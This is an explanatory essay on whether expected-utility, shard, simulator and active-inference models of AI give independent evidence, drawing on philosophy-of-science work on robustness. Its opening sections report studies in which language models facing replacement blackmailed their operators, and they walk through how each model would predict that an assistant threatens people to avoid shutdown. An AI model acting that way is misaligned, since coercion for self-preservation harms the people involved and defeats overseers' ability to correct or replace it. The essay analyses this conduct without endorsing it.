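# How independent are the expected-utility, shard, simulator and active-inference models of AI?

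## Four models of AI agents and the argument from their agreement

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of this work depends on agent models, which are general theories of how an advanced AI system will behave. Four come up often. The expected-utility model, which comes from economics and decision theory, treats an AI system as a maximizer of some quantity. Shard theory treats a trained system's values as a collection of learned influences that switch on in particular situations. On the simulator view, a language model predicts text, and its predictions produce characters. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between what a system predicts and what it observes.

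The four models sometimes lead to the same conclusion, and some people count that agreement as additional evidence, much as a second witness adds to the testimony of the first. Whether they are right depends on how independent the models are, which is a separate question from whether any of them is correct.

We can show how the four models work with one situation, in which an AI assistant learns that its operator is going to replace it. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic created this situation for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They placed 16 leading language models in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails on their own. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes one version in which the AI system could discover that another AI agent with different goals was about to replace it. In numerous cases the system acted against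 the company, sometimes with blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These language models date from the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old. Each of the four agent models offers an explanation of why an AI system might behave this way, and the explanations have little in common on the surface.

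### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in two stages.

Pre-training uses self-supervised prediction. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 when *p* is one half and 3 when *p* is one eighth.

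Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant, in large part by reinforcement learning. The network now produces its own outputs, a person or program gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes whatever led to high reward more probable. Both stages shape a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation or, for a language model, to the possible next tokens. People who favor different agent models can agree on all of this but disagree about what kind of thing the finished policy is.

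### The expected-utility model

On the expected-utility model, an AI system is a chooser with a single standard for judging outcomes. A utility function *U* gives every outcome *o* a number, higher for outcomes that the system ranks higher, and having a goal means having such a function. For each available action *a*, the system weights the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

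EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)

It then takes the action with the largest sum. To predict its behavior, one needs to know its utility function, beliefs and options.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected-utility theory its modern form in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. They had economic behavior in mind, but Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later reasoned about arbitrarily capable AI in similar terms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues for moving past this approach, distinguishes two uses of the theory in the field: describing, at least approximately, how people decide, and setting the standard of rationality by which researchers design and analyze AI systems.

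Suppose the assistant's utility is 1 if a certain project gets finished and 0 if not. The assistant is certain to finish the project if it stays, while its successor would have a 10% chance. A threatening email has a 40% chance of stopping the replacement. Accepting the replacement has an expected utility of 0.1, and sending the threat has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the assistant sends it. Survival matters in this calculation only because it makes the project more likely to be finished, and the same would hold for most other goals. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue some of the same means, a pattern alignment researchers call instrumental convergence.

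### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed shard theory in 2022, starting with human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice of their post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the central idea that these values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by past reinforcement. In its example, seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward center. The brain then credits the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke, and those thoughts become more likely to return in similar circumstances. Over time, this builds a shard for friendship.

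Pope and Turner meant shard theory to apply to AI as well as to people. *Shard Theory*, the Alignment Forum's short description of the research program, defines shards as behavior-steering computations in neural networks, "biological and artificial". On this view, an AI system is largely a bundle of such computations, and a goal is whatever an active shard steers toward. Shards that are active at the same time can conflict, and Pope and Turner describe the outcome as a kind of bidding, in which a shard for juice bids for plans that involve juice and perhaps against plans that do not. The introduction to a 2023 interview with Pope on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, raised the question of whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", and shard theorists expect something closer to the mishmash.

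The shard model's prediction about the assistant therefore depends on its training history and the details of the moment. If the assistant earned reward for completing tasks despite obstacles, news of a replacement may activate a shard, since the replacement is another obstacle. If it also earned reward for deferring to its operators, another shard may bid against any plan that includes a threat. The assistant might even act differently if it found the news in a forwarded email than if the operator told it directly. An expected-utility maximizer would act the same way in both cases if its beliefs and options were the same.

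### The simulator view

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the simulator view in *Simulators*, an essay published by the alignment company Conjecture on 2 September 2022. Alignment theorists had mostly expected powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning and to look like an agent with a goal. GPT-3, one of the most striking AI systems of the time, was instead trained by self-supervised prediction and had no evident goal beyond continuing the text. Janus therefore distinguished the simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the trained network, a general rule for how text continues. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears when the rule is run, as the program repeatedly draws a token from the network's probabilities and adds it to the text. If the prompt describes a smuggler who has to cross four borders, the smuggler is a simulacrum and will plan bribes and visas.

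Janus compares the network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics that the student obeys. Knowledge and goals likewise belong to the simulacra, the characters that the network simulates. One network can run characters with opposite aims, in different conversations or in the same scene, and at any level of skill up to its own. To predict behavior, one asks what would plausibly follow the text so far.

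In *Simulators*, janus considers whether the network is still an agent, one that values accurate prediction, as a defender of the expected-utility model could argue. Janus says such an agent would write predictable text to make its task easier, and would resist being shut down because it can't predict anything while it is off. But in pre-training the network's guesses have no effects that could be rewarded, because the training procedure only compares each guess with text that already exists. Janus writes that GPT seems to have no preference among the characters it runs, and no objection when a character ends with its scene.

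This argument has a gap when applied to today's assistants, because post-training does score a language model's own outputs, sometimes after long series of actions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, restate the view for AI systems that have been through both pre-training and post-training. Pre-training teaches the network to simulate a large cast of characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. They leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behavior in the AI system.

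What the assistant does about its replacement then depends on which character the network casts it as. The training text contains plenty of fictional machines that turn on their operators (Marks and colleagues cite the Terminator and HAL 9000), and a network that casts the Assistant as one of them will have it write the threatening email. To demonstrate the effect, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued it with "making paperclips". That is the standard goal of the misaligned AI in stories and thought experiments, and they find it extremely implausible that any part of post-training had encouraged it.

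### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed active inference from the 2000s onward, first as a theory of the brain and later of living systems in general. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explains it to lay listeners in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. In the older picture of perception, the brain receives data from the senses and processes them, layer by layer, into something abstract. Friston and others reverse this direction. In their account, the brain constantly predicts what the senses are about to deliver, using a generative model, which is a learned probability model that can predict or produce the kind of data it was trained on. Only the difference between prediction and input travels inward.

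Movement can also shrink that difference, which is why the theory is called "active" inference. In Kulveit's example, someone whose hand is empty predicts that in a few seconds they will be holding a cup of tea. They can either drop the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup. Kulveit said on AXRP that neuroscientists now find the claim about perception fairly uncontroversial but still disagree about whether the same equations govern action.

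In active inference, a goal is a prediction that the system keeps despite contrary evidence. Kulveit points out that without such predictions, the system would mainly try to make its environment more predictable, which would not get an animal the food it needs. These predictions are usually modeled as fixed priors. For example, evolution has fixed the body temperature that the brain expects, so when the body is cold, the brain does not lower its expectation, and the person has to act to warm up. Over a lifetime, more specific expectations develop around the fixed ones. Someone who firmly expects to be wearing a sweater outdoors in cool weather will pick up the sweater on the way out. An active-inference agent chooses actions by minimizing expected free energy, a quantity that combines its preferences with the value of information or of keeping options open.

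Now suppose the assistant's generative model contains a firm expectation that it will still be handling the company's email next month. The notice of replacement contradicts this. If the assistant can revise the expectation, it does so and keeps working until its last day. Otherwise, it can only remove the mismatch by changing what happens at the company, for example by sending a threatening email. Kulveit considers language models atypical cases of active inference, though, because what they write affects the world but the effects come back into training slowly, if at all.

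### The argument from agreement

Each of the four accounts has a version that ends with the threatening email. Let C be the claim that an advanced AI system that learns of its coming replacement will tend to act to prevent it. Someone who takes the agreement as evidence for C reasons as follows:

1. The four agent models differ from one another.
2. Each of them implies C.
3. Different agent models would be unlikely to agree on C if C were false.
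4. So their agreement supports C.

Premise 1 is true of most pairs. An expected-utility maximizer has one ranking of all outcomes, while a system of shards need not have any. The premise is harder to defend for the simulator view and active inference. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, an essay built mostly on Kulveit's ideas, includes a table that translates between them: "simulator" becomes "generative model", predictive loss becomes the minimization of prediction error, and the next token becomes sensory input. The essay finds hardly any deep conceptual difference between simulators and generative models. It does take seriously that a pure simulator has no influence on its own future inputs, but it expects this difference to shrink as language models learn more quickly from the effects of what they write.

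Premise 2 holds only if each of the four models is given its own added assumptions. The expected-utility model yields C for most utility functions, but a system whose utility depends on the operator's decisions taking effect would step aside. Shard theory yields C if the shards that favor staying outbid the others. Active inference yields it if the expectation of staying in place is fixed. On the simulator view, whether C follows depends on the characters in the training data, which developers can change. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about AI characters who are comfortable with being turned off, and they cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of benign AI in the pre-training data led to a more benign assistant. Someone has to choose the assumptions for each model, and a person who already expects C can easily choose ones that yield it.

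Even if both of those premises are granted, nothing follows about C without premise 3. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent model, taken alone, would support a false conclusion one time in five. If their errors are independent, all four will support the same false conclusion only one time in 625, so their agreement is strong evidence. If all four err for the same reason, they will do so together one time in five, and the other three models add no evidence to the first. The kind of difference that premise 1 describes does not settle which case holds, because agent models from separate disciplines, with separate vocabularies, can still share the assumption that leads them wrong. The following sections therefore test premise 3.

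Roman Leventov comes close to asserting it in *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*. Leventov is writing about theories of cognition and human values, including shard theory, and thinks it "very unlikely" that all the existing ones share a "blind spot". The post gives no further reason for this, and its main argument hardly needs one. Leventov recommends using several theories for coverage. One might capture 90% of the complexity of human values, a second might bring the total to 95% and a third to 97%, though Leventov calls these percentages fictitious. Each theory adds coverage by differing from the others. The argument from agreement relies instead on the points where the theories coincide, and at those points a shared blind spot would look the same as a confirmed result.

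The comments under Pope and Turner's post on shard theory contain a small but complete example of the argument, with two theories instead of four. A reader noticed that the bidding of shards closely resembles a description of decision-making in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. The description comes from the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*, and the reader had found it in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017). Different regions of the lamprey's brain each specialize in one behavior, such as tracking prey, fleeing a predator or clinging to a rock. Each region sends a bid to a structure called the striatum, and the bid is stronger the more the circumstances call for that behavior. All behaviors are off by default, and the striatum releases the one with the strongest bid.

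The reader concluded that Pope and Turner might have rederived something neuroscientists had known for a while, and that this "independent corroboration" made shard theory even more likely to be broadly correct. The resemblance is real, but its independence is doubtful because, according to CHAI, Pope and Turner started from neuroscientifically grounded theories, reinforcement learning and predictive processing. A theory with those beginnings would probably resemble a neuroscientist's account of how brains select actions even if it were wrong about AI systems. Another comment in the same thread said that the descriptions, and even the terms, were very similar to those in the literature on hierarchical reinforcement learning, and pointed to a 1999 paper by Sutton, Precup and Singh. The lamprey, a fish that selects among competing bids, is some evidence about how vertebrate brains choose, including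 human ones, but it can't show whether a network trained to predict text chooses in the same way.

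## What it means for two models to be independent

People tend to defend premise 3, that different agent models would be unlikely to agree on C if C were false, by saying the models are independent. But philosophers of science use "independent" in several senses, and not all of them support premise 3.

Most philosophical work on independence concerns experiments and measurements. A robustness argument holds that a conclusion is more credible because several different methods reach it. In the best-known case, the physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist because thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) gave results that agreed. Whether agreement between models should carry the same weight has been disputed since the biologist Richard Levins recommended relying on it in 1966.

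### Different materials, assumptions and theories

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use "ontic independence" for the kind of independence most philosophers have had in mind. Two lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Ian Hacking, for example, argued that we can trust what several kinds of microscope all show, because they work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

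We can check for ontic independence without asking what the evidence is supposed to show. A light microscope and an electron microscope are different instruments whatever specimen is under them. By this standard the expected-utility model and shard theory do well, and the simulator view and active inference do worse. But premise 3 is about one particular claim, and we can't tell from a general comparison of two models how likely they are to be wrong together about that claim.

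### Independence as a matter of probability

The textbook definition of independence in probability theory is unconditional. Two reports E₁ and E₂ are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, so that P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) · P(E₂).

Good evidence usually fails this test. Stegenga and Menon borrow an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a newspaper and a radio station both report on a baseball game. If the radio station reports a home win, the newspaper is more likely to report one too, because both reports depend on what happened in the game. Likewise, if the four agent models are any good, learning that one of them supports C should make us expect the others to support it too.

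What we want is independence once the result of the game is fixed. If we already know that the home team won, the radio report gives us no further help in predicting the newspaper, unless the newspaper copies from the radio. This is conditional independence, and it has two parts:

P(E₁ and E₂ | C) = P(E₁ | C) · P(E₂ | C)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not-C) = P(E₁ | not-C) · P(E₂ | not-C)

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not-C), which is how much more probable the evidence is if C is true than if C is false. By Bayes' theorem, we update on evidence by multiplying the odds of C by this ratio. Dividing the first equation above by the second shows that the ratio for both reports together is the product of their separate ratios.

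Suppose an agent model supports a claim C with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false. Its support then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the models are conditionally independent given whether C is true, the combined ratio is 9 when two such models support C and 81 when four do. Support from all four would move someone from even odds on C to about 99% confidence.

The equation for not-C is the one that premise 3 relies on, and the earlier figure of one in 625 assumed it.

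Stegenga and Menon prove that if two pieces of evidence each favor a hypothesis and are conditionally independent, the two together favor it more than either does alone. They don't think this justifies the large extra support that people often attribute to agreement, and they point out that researchers can rarely know that both equations hold. They write about empirical evidence and explicitly leave models aside. The multiplication works for anything that has a likelihood ratio, but a model's ratio is above 1 only if models of its kind support true claims more often than false ones, which needs a separate argument.

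### Why different assumptions are not enough

Ontic independence does not guarantee conditional independence. Stegenga and Menon give a counterexample about a murder. Half of a detective's suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Among the suspects, 60% of those from La Jolla and 40% of the others are blond, and the same percentages have type A blood. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%.

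But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both blond hair and type A blood, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Each clue has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying them would give 2.25, but the correct combined ratio is 0.5. The laboratory methods for hair and blood share no substantive assumption. The dependence comes from how often the two traits occur together among the suspects, so comparing the laboratory methods would not reveal it.

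Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that many real cases are like it, but something similar could happen with agent models. The expected-utility model applies best to a system coherent enough to rank all outcomes, and shard theory to one whose separate influences still compete. If few systems fit both descriptions, each model's support for C on its own terms is weak evidence about a system that fits both.

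### The mesosome

A more ordinary failure occurs when methods that look different share a step. In 1953 Chapman and Hillier described membranous bodies inside bacteria that they had photographed with an electron microscope, and in 1960 Fitz-James named them mesosomes. Fitz-James preserved the cells with several techniques, found the structures with both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to have seen them in living bacteria using a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species, and research on their function continued into the 1970s.

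*Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (Nanninga, 2023) describes how the evidence for mesosomes was discredited. Around 1967 Nanninga, an electron microscopist in Amsterdam, began to study the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracturing. This technique involves freezing living cells, breaking them open in a vacuum and making a replica of the broken surface, without any chemical preservative. The cells had no visible mesosomes. When Nanninga treated them with osmium tetroxide, a standard preservative, before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes with open hostility, but biologists now regard mesosomes as artifacts of chemical preparation.

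Fitz-James's argument is an example of pseudorobustness, which is agreement that comes from a shared source of error rather than from the truth of the conclusion. According to Stegenga and Menon, the observations relied on the same technique for preparing the samples, and changing the microscope couldn't undo the effects of that preparation.

They also apply the term "pseudorobust" to arguments in which a shared error was only a serious possibility. Their example is a 1944 paper in which Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can turn harmless pneumococcus bacteria into virulent ones, including its chemical composition, its molecular weight and the effects of various enzymes. All six analyses used material that the team had purified in the same way, and critics objected that it could contain up to 5% protein without the available tests detecting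 it. That protein, rather than the DNA, might have caused the change. Showing that an agreement is pseudorobust removes the extra credibility that the conclusion gained from the number of methods, but the conclusion can still be true, as it was for Avery's team.

Philosophers still disagree about what the mesosome episode shows about robustness. In *Defending Robustness* (1994), Culp replied to a historian who thought robustness had failed as a guide, and argued that the more robust body of data was eventually evidence against the mesosome. Hudson criticized this account in *Mesosomes* (1999). According to Stegenga and Menon, Hudson's view was that the scientists paid less attention to how many methods agreed than to one method they thought more reliable.

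### A shared assumption that may be wrong

Few methods could pass a test that forbade all shared assumptions. Stegenga and Menon doubt that two lines of evidence ever rest on entirely separate background theories. Two instruments may both depend on wave optics, for example, but this is harmless because wave optics is so well confirmed that its probability is practically one. A shared assumption does harm only if it is open to doubt, since the methods may then agree because the assumption is false.

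A list of what the four agent models have in common wouldn't be enough to judge how independent they are. Shared reliance on the ordinary rules of probability would be little cause for worry, but a shared assumption that a trained network has goals that outlast a single conversation would be more worrying, because people in the field dispute it.

We can calculate how much harm a doubtful assumption does. The following numbers are illustrative. As before, each model supports C with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false, as long as the shared assumption is sound. Now let the assumption be unsound with probability 0.4, and suppose that in that case every model supports C regardless of the facts. For *n* models that all support C, the likelihood ratio is

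(0.6 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.4) / (0.6 · 0.3ⁿ + 0.4)

This is about 1.62 for one model, 1.95 for two, 2.01 for three and 1.96 for four. These values are in the bottom row of this table, and the rows above it give the values when the assumption is less doubtful.

| Probability that the shared assumption is unsound | One model | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
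| 0.01 | 2.93 | 8.19 | 19.9 | 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 4.58 | 6.08 | 6.44 |
| 0.4 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 2.01 | 1.96 |

Even a 1% chance of a shared error cuts the ratio of 81 by more than half. At a 40% chance, four agreeing models provide less evidence than one model whose assumption we know to be sound. The effective number of models, meaning the number of fully independent models that would carry the same information, is then far below four.

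The fourth agreement lowers the ratio because unanimity is evidence of the shared error. Suppose three models have already supported C. If C is false, three models with a sound assumption would all support it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the assumption is 96% likely to be unsound, and an unsound assumption guarantees that the fourth model will support C too. If C is true, three agreements are likely whether or not the assumption is sound. The assumption then still has a 52% chance of being sound, in which case the fourth model has a 10% chance of not supporting C. Overall, the fourth model will support C with a probability of 97.3% if C is false and 94.8% if C is true, so its agreement counts slightly against C.

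In this example, the evidence for C is stronger if exactly one of the four models fails to support it. A model can fail to support C only if the assumption is sound, so one such failure proves that the assumption is sound. Three models for C and one against give a likelihood ratio of 3.86, about twice the ratio when all four support C.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police identity parades. Gunn and colleagues estimated from published experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the parade is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from 50%, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches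 95%. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule for the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges. If all 23 found the defendant guilty, the defendant went free.

The ratio falls from 81 to 1.96 partly because the assumption is doubtful and partly because all four models share it. If each model instead had its own assumption, again with a 40% chance of being unsound, and these assumptions failed independently, the ratio would be 1.62 to the fourth power, or about 6.9. Doubt alone therefore reduces the ratio from 81 to 6.9, and sharing the assumption reduces it further to 1.96.

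In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier prove that, other things being equal, two reports always confirm a hypothesis more when their sources of error are separate than when they share one. Their proof models a shared error much as this example does, as a bias that pushes both reports the same way. They also show that two reports on different consequences of a hypothesis sometimes confirm it less than two reports on the same consequence, so more variety isn't always better.

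If an unsound assumption were equally likely to push all four models toward C or away from it, instead of always toward C, the ratio for four agreeing models would rise to 2.90, still a little below the 2.95 for three.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Freeze-fracturing does not use chemical preservation, so Nanninga didn't have to estimate the probability that preservation was producing mesosomes. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), holds that methods are diverse in a robustness argument when they differ in this way, and rejects all definitions of diversity based on probabilistic independence.

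Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving about in water. He then saw the same motion with pollen from other plants and with powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Perrin later used such results to argue that the unseen agitation of molecules in the liquid causes the motion.

These experiments were very similar, so a fault in one was likely to be a fault in the others. They weren't conditionally independent either. If the molecular explanation were false and the motion came from a vital force in living matter, seeing one kind of pollen move would make it much more probable that the next kind would move too. The equation for the case where the hypothesis is false therefore doesn't hold. Yet the series was good evidence, because each new experiment could rule out another explanation.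 Other pollens ruled out the peculiar shape of the *Clarkia* grains as the cause, and minerals ruled out a vital force.

On Schupbach's account, a new method counts as diverse if it can discriminate between the favored explanation and a rival that earlier results did not rule out. The favored explanation leads us to expect the same result again, while the rival leads us to expect that it will disappear. Eliminating the rival adds much support only if the rival was plausible to begin with. If the favored explanation has a probability of 40% and the rival 30%, eliminating the rival raises the favored explanation to about 57%, provided that the remaining alternatives predicted the new result as well as the favored explanation did.

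Stegenga and Menon accept much of Schupbach's criticism. They claim only that conditional independence guarantees some increase in support, not that every good robustness argument has such independence. For the four agent models, conditional independence determines whether we may multiply, and Schupbach's account helps us decide which further model is worth consulting.

In the example above, a fifth model that supports C and rests on the same doubtful assumption lowers the ratio from 1.96 to 1.88. If the fifth model doesn't need the assumption, its support raises the ratio to 5.88, even if it resembles the other four in every other respect. If we suspect that the models agree on C because they assume goals that outlast a conversation, we should look for a model that doesn't assume such goals and see whether it still leads to C.

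Schupbach intends the account to cover models as well as experiments. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that it fails for a large class of models, those that make incompatible assumptions about the real system when the conclusion we care about is also about that system. Moving molecules can explain moving grains because both are part of the world. But shard theory's implying C is a fact about the theory, so even if C is true and real AI systems do resist replacement, that alone doesn't explain why the theory implies it. The explanation would also require that the models are adequate for judging C, and not by luck.

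Harris then asks what we could believe about two models with incompatible assumptions, and compares them to people in a room whom an investigator questions about a murder. In one room, at most one person can have seen it. If two people name the same suspect, they can't both be witnesses, so the explanation that Schupbach's account needs has a probability of zero. In another room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. No rival explanation would lead us to expect a different answer from the second person, so asking them is pointless.

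According to Harris, someone who doesn't know which room they are in is no better off, because each possibility lacks something the account requires. This step is less convincing than the others, because a person who is unsure gives some probability to both models being adequate and some to the result depending on an assumption that only the first model makes. If the second model yields the same result without that assumption, this counts against the result depending on it, much as Schupbach's account requires.

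The four agent models can fail to be independent in two ways. The expected-utility model and shard theory can't both be true, at least if we take each as a complete account of the same AI system, since a system can't both have a single ranking of all outcomes and lack one. The simulator view and active inference can both be true, but to the extent that one is a translation of the other, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

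Harris does think that agreement in the room with one witness can be evidence. If we know that exactly one person saw the murder, and we have no reason to suspect collusion, each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness is among those who agree. We don't need to explain why the others agree. Similarly, we might hope that the more models agree, the more likely it is that an adequate one is among them. Harris notes that this depends on knowing something about what an adequate model could look like and how well the available models cover the possibilities. The investigator knows that a witness is in the room, but nobody yet knows whether any of the four agent models is adequate for judging C.

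## Whether agreement between models, as opposed to measurements, is evidence

The thing that a witness, newspaper or microscope reports on helps to cause the report, which is not true of agent models. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) gives the example of someone who steps on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. Any of the scales might be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all had faults that led to the same wrong number. If the person really weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because the weight causes every reading.

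A model's result follows from its assumptions. Shard theory can imply that AI systems will resist replacement even if none ever does. So the argument about the scales doesn't carry over to models unless we have some further reason to think that these particular models would all lead to C if C were true. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether there is such a reason, mostly with examples from biology, economics and climate science.

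### Levins and the Volterra principle

In 1966, Levins recommended relying on agreement between models in population biology, all of which contain false assumptions. He wanted to know whether a result came from the essentials of a model or from its simplifications, so he proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, then "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *A strategy to what end?*, a historical study of Levins's paper, takes this phrase to mean that we can be confident the results don't come from an unrealistic assumption in one of the models.

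The standard example is the Volterra principle. During the First World War the share of predators among the fish of the Adriatic Sea went up, and the mathematician Vito Volterra looked for an explanation in two equations:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

*V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate *r* and predators die at rate *m*. Predators attack at rate *a* and turn prey into more predators with efficiency *b*. The populations balance when *V* = *m*/(*ab*) and *P* = *r*/*a*. Anything that kills both species at the same rate, such as fishing or a general poison, lowers *r* and raises *m*, which shifts the balance toward more prey and fewer predators. With *r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.3, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the populations balance at 300 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills both at a rate of 0.1 changes this to 400 prey and 40 predators.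 The war reduced fishing, so it had the opposite effect.

In these equations, prey without predators would multiply forever. If we correct this by adding a limit of 1,000 prey, the balance becomes 300 prey and 35 predators without the poison, and 400 prey and 20 predators with it. The numbers of predators have changed, but the poison still helps the prey and harms the predators. Modelers have also let the prey take cover, and Weisberg and Reisman (2008) obtained the same result from a simulation that follows individual animals. All these models share negative coupling, meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey, and more prey lead to more predators. The Volterra principle is therefore a conditional, of a kind philosophers call a robust theorem. Other things being equal, if two species are negatively coupled, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

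### The objection that nobody has observed anything

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that treating agreement between models as evidence is a non-empirical form of confirmation. Levins later summarized their argument as three cases. If we know that one of the models is true, and all of them imply a result R, then R is true. If we know that all of them are false, their agreement doesn't make R true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove R either. The four agent models belong to the last case. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that deriving R from another model doesn't change how probable our observations are if R is true, so the observations support R no more than before.

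In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that the three cases leave out most scientific models, which are partly true and partly false. Suppose the models share a core K but differ in their auxiliary assumptions, A₁, A₂ and so on. If K together with each auxiliary implies R, then K implies R whenever at least one of the auxiliaries holds. If the auxiliaries cover every admissible possibility, K alone implies R. If they cover only a wide range, we may say that K usually implies R, which Levins considered unexciting as a mathematical theorem but possibly good biology. Modelers use observation to choose the core and the plausible auxiliaries, and again to test what follows.

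This is a good defense of a weaker claim than the one Orzack and Sober attacked. The agreement supports the link from K to R, but confidence in R itself has to come from confidence in K. This is not a serious problem in ecology, where we can observe predators eating prey.

### Why a shared core rules out independence

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) tried to bring models closer to measuring instruments. They separated a model's core assumptions from two kinds of auxiliary assumption. Galilean assumptions set aside real influences, such as a limited food supply for the prey, to isolate the mechanism being studied. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable, and a result that depends on one of them may be an artifact.

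They then proposed a version of conditional independence. Given that R is true of the real system, learning that R follows from K and A₁ should not change how likely we think it is that R also follows from K and A₂.

Harris argues that models with a shared core can't meet this condition. Suppose we know that poison increases the prey in some real system, but not why. We then have little reason to expect this result, R, from a model built on negative coupling. Once one such model yields R, we suspect that negative coupling is responsible, and we expect the next model with the same core to yield it too. As an illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that the core is what matters, in which case each model yields R with probability 0.9, and that otherwise each yields it with probability 0.1. We give the second model a 50% chance of yielding R before any derivation, and 82% after the first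 model succeeds. This doesn't happen with the scales, because we knew from the start that they respond to weight.

Harris also considers a repaired condition, which assumes that R depends on K in the real world. We would then expect R from any model that contains K, so we learn less from one model's success about whether another will succeed. But models usually share some simplifications besides K, and these make their results correlated. Where they use rival simplifications instead, the success of one can count against the other. For instance, suppose two models use different formulas for how many prey a predator catches, and at most one formula can be adequate. Deriving R with the first is then some reason to think the second is inadequate, and so to expect R from it less. Harris concludes that the repaired condition fails in most cases of this kind, if not all.

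*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts that the original condition fails and argues that it should. We expect the second model to yield R because the first has made us more confident that K matters, and that added confidence is the benefit agreement was supposed to bring. Our confidence can rise slightly if just one auxiliary assumption we had suspected of producing R turns out to be unnecessary. High confidence in the robust theorem requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably unnecessary for R. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, doubts that varying the models can settle the worries about all tractability assumptions.

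### The case for treating models like experiments

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, holds that agreement between models confirms in exactly the same way as agreement between experiments. Let H be the claim that an object that has fallen for one second is moving at about 10 meters per second. A reading of 10 on a radar gun makes H more probable, provided that the gun is well designed and someone uses it properly. A calculation from a model of free fall also makes H more probable, under the same proviso. For any two reports E₁ and E₂, the combined likelihood ratio is

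P(E₁ and E₂ | H) / P(E₁ and E₂ | not-H) = [S(H) / S(not-H)] · LR₁ · LR₂

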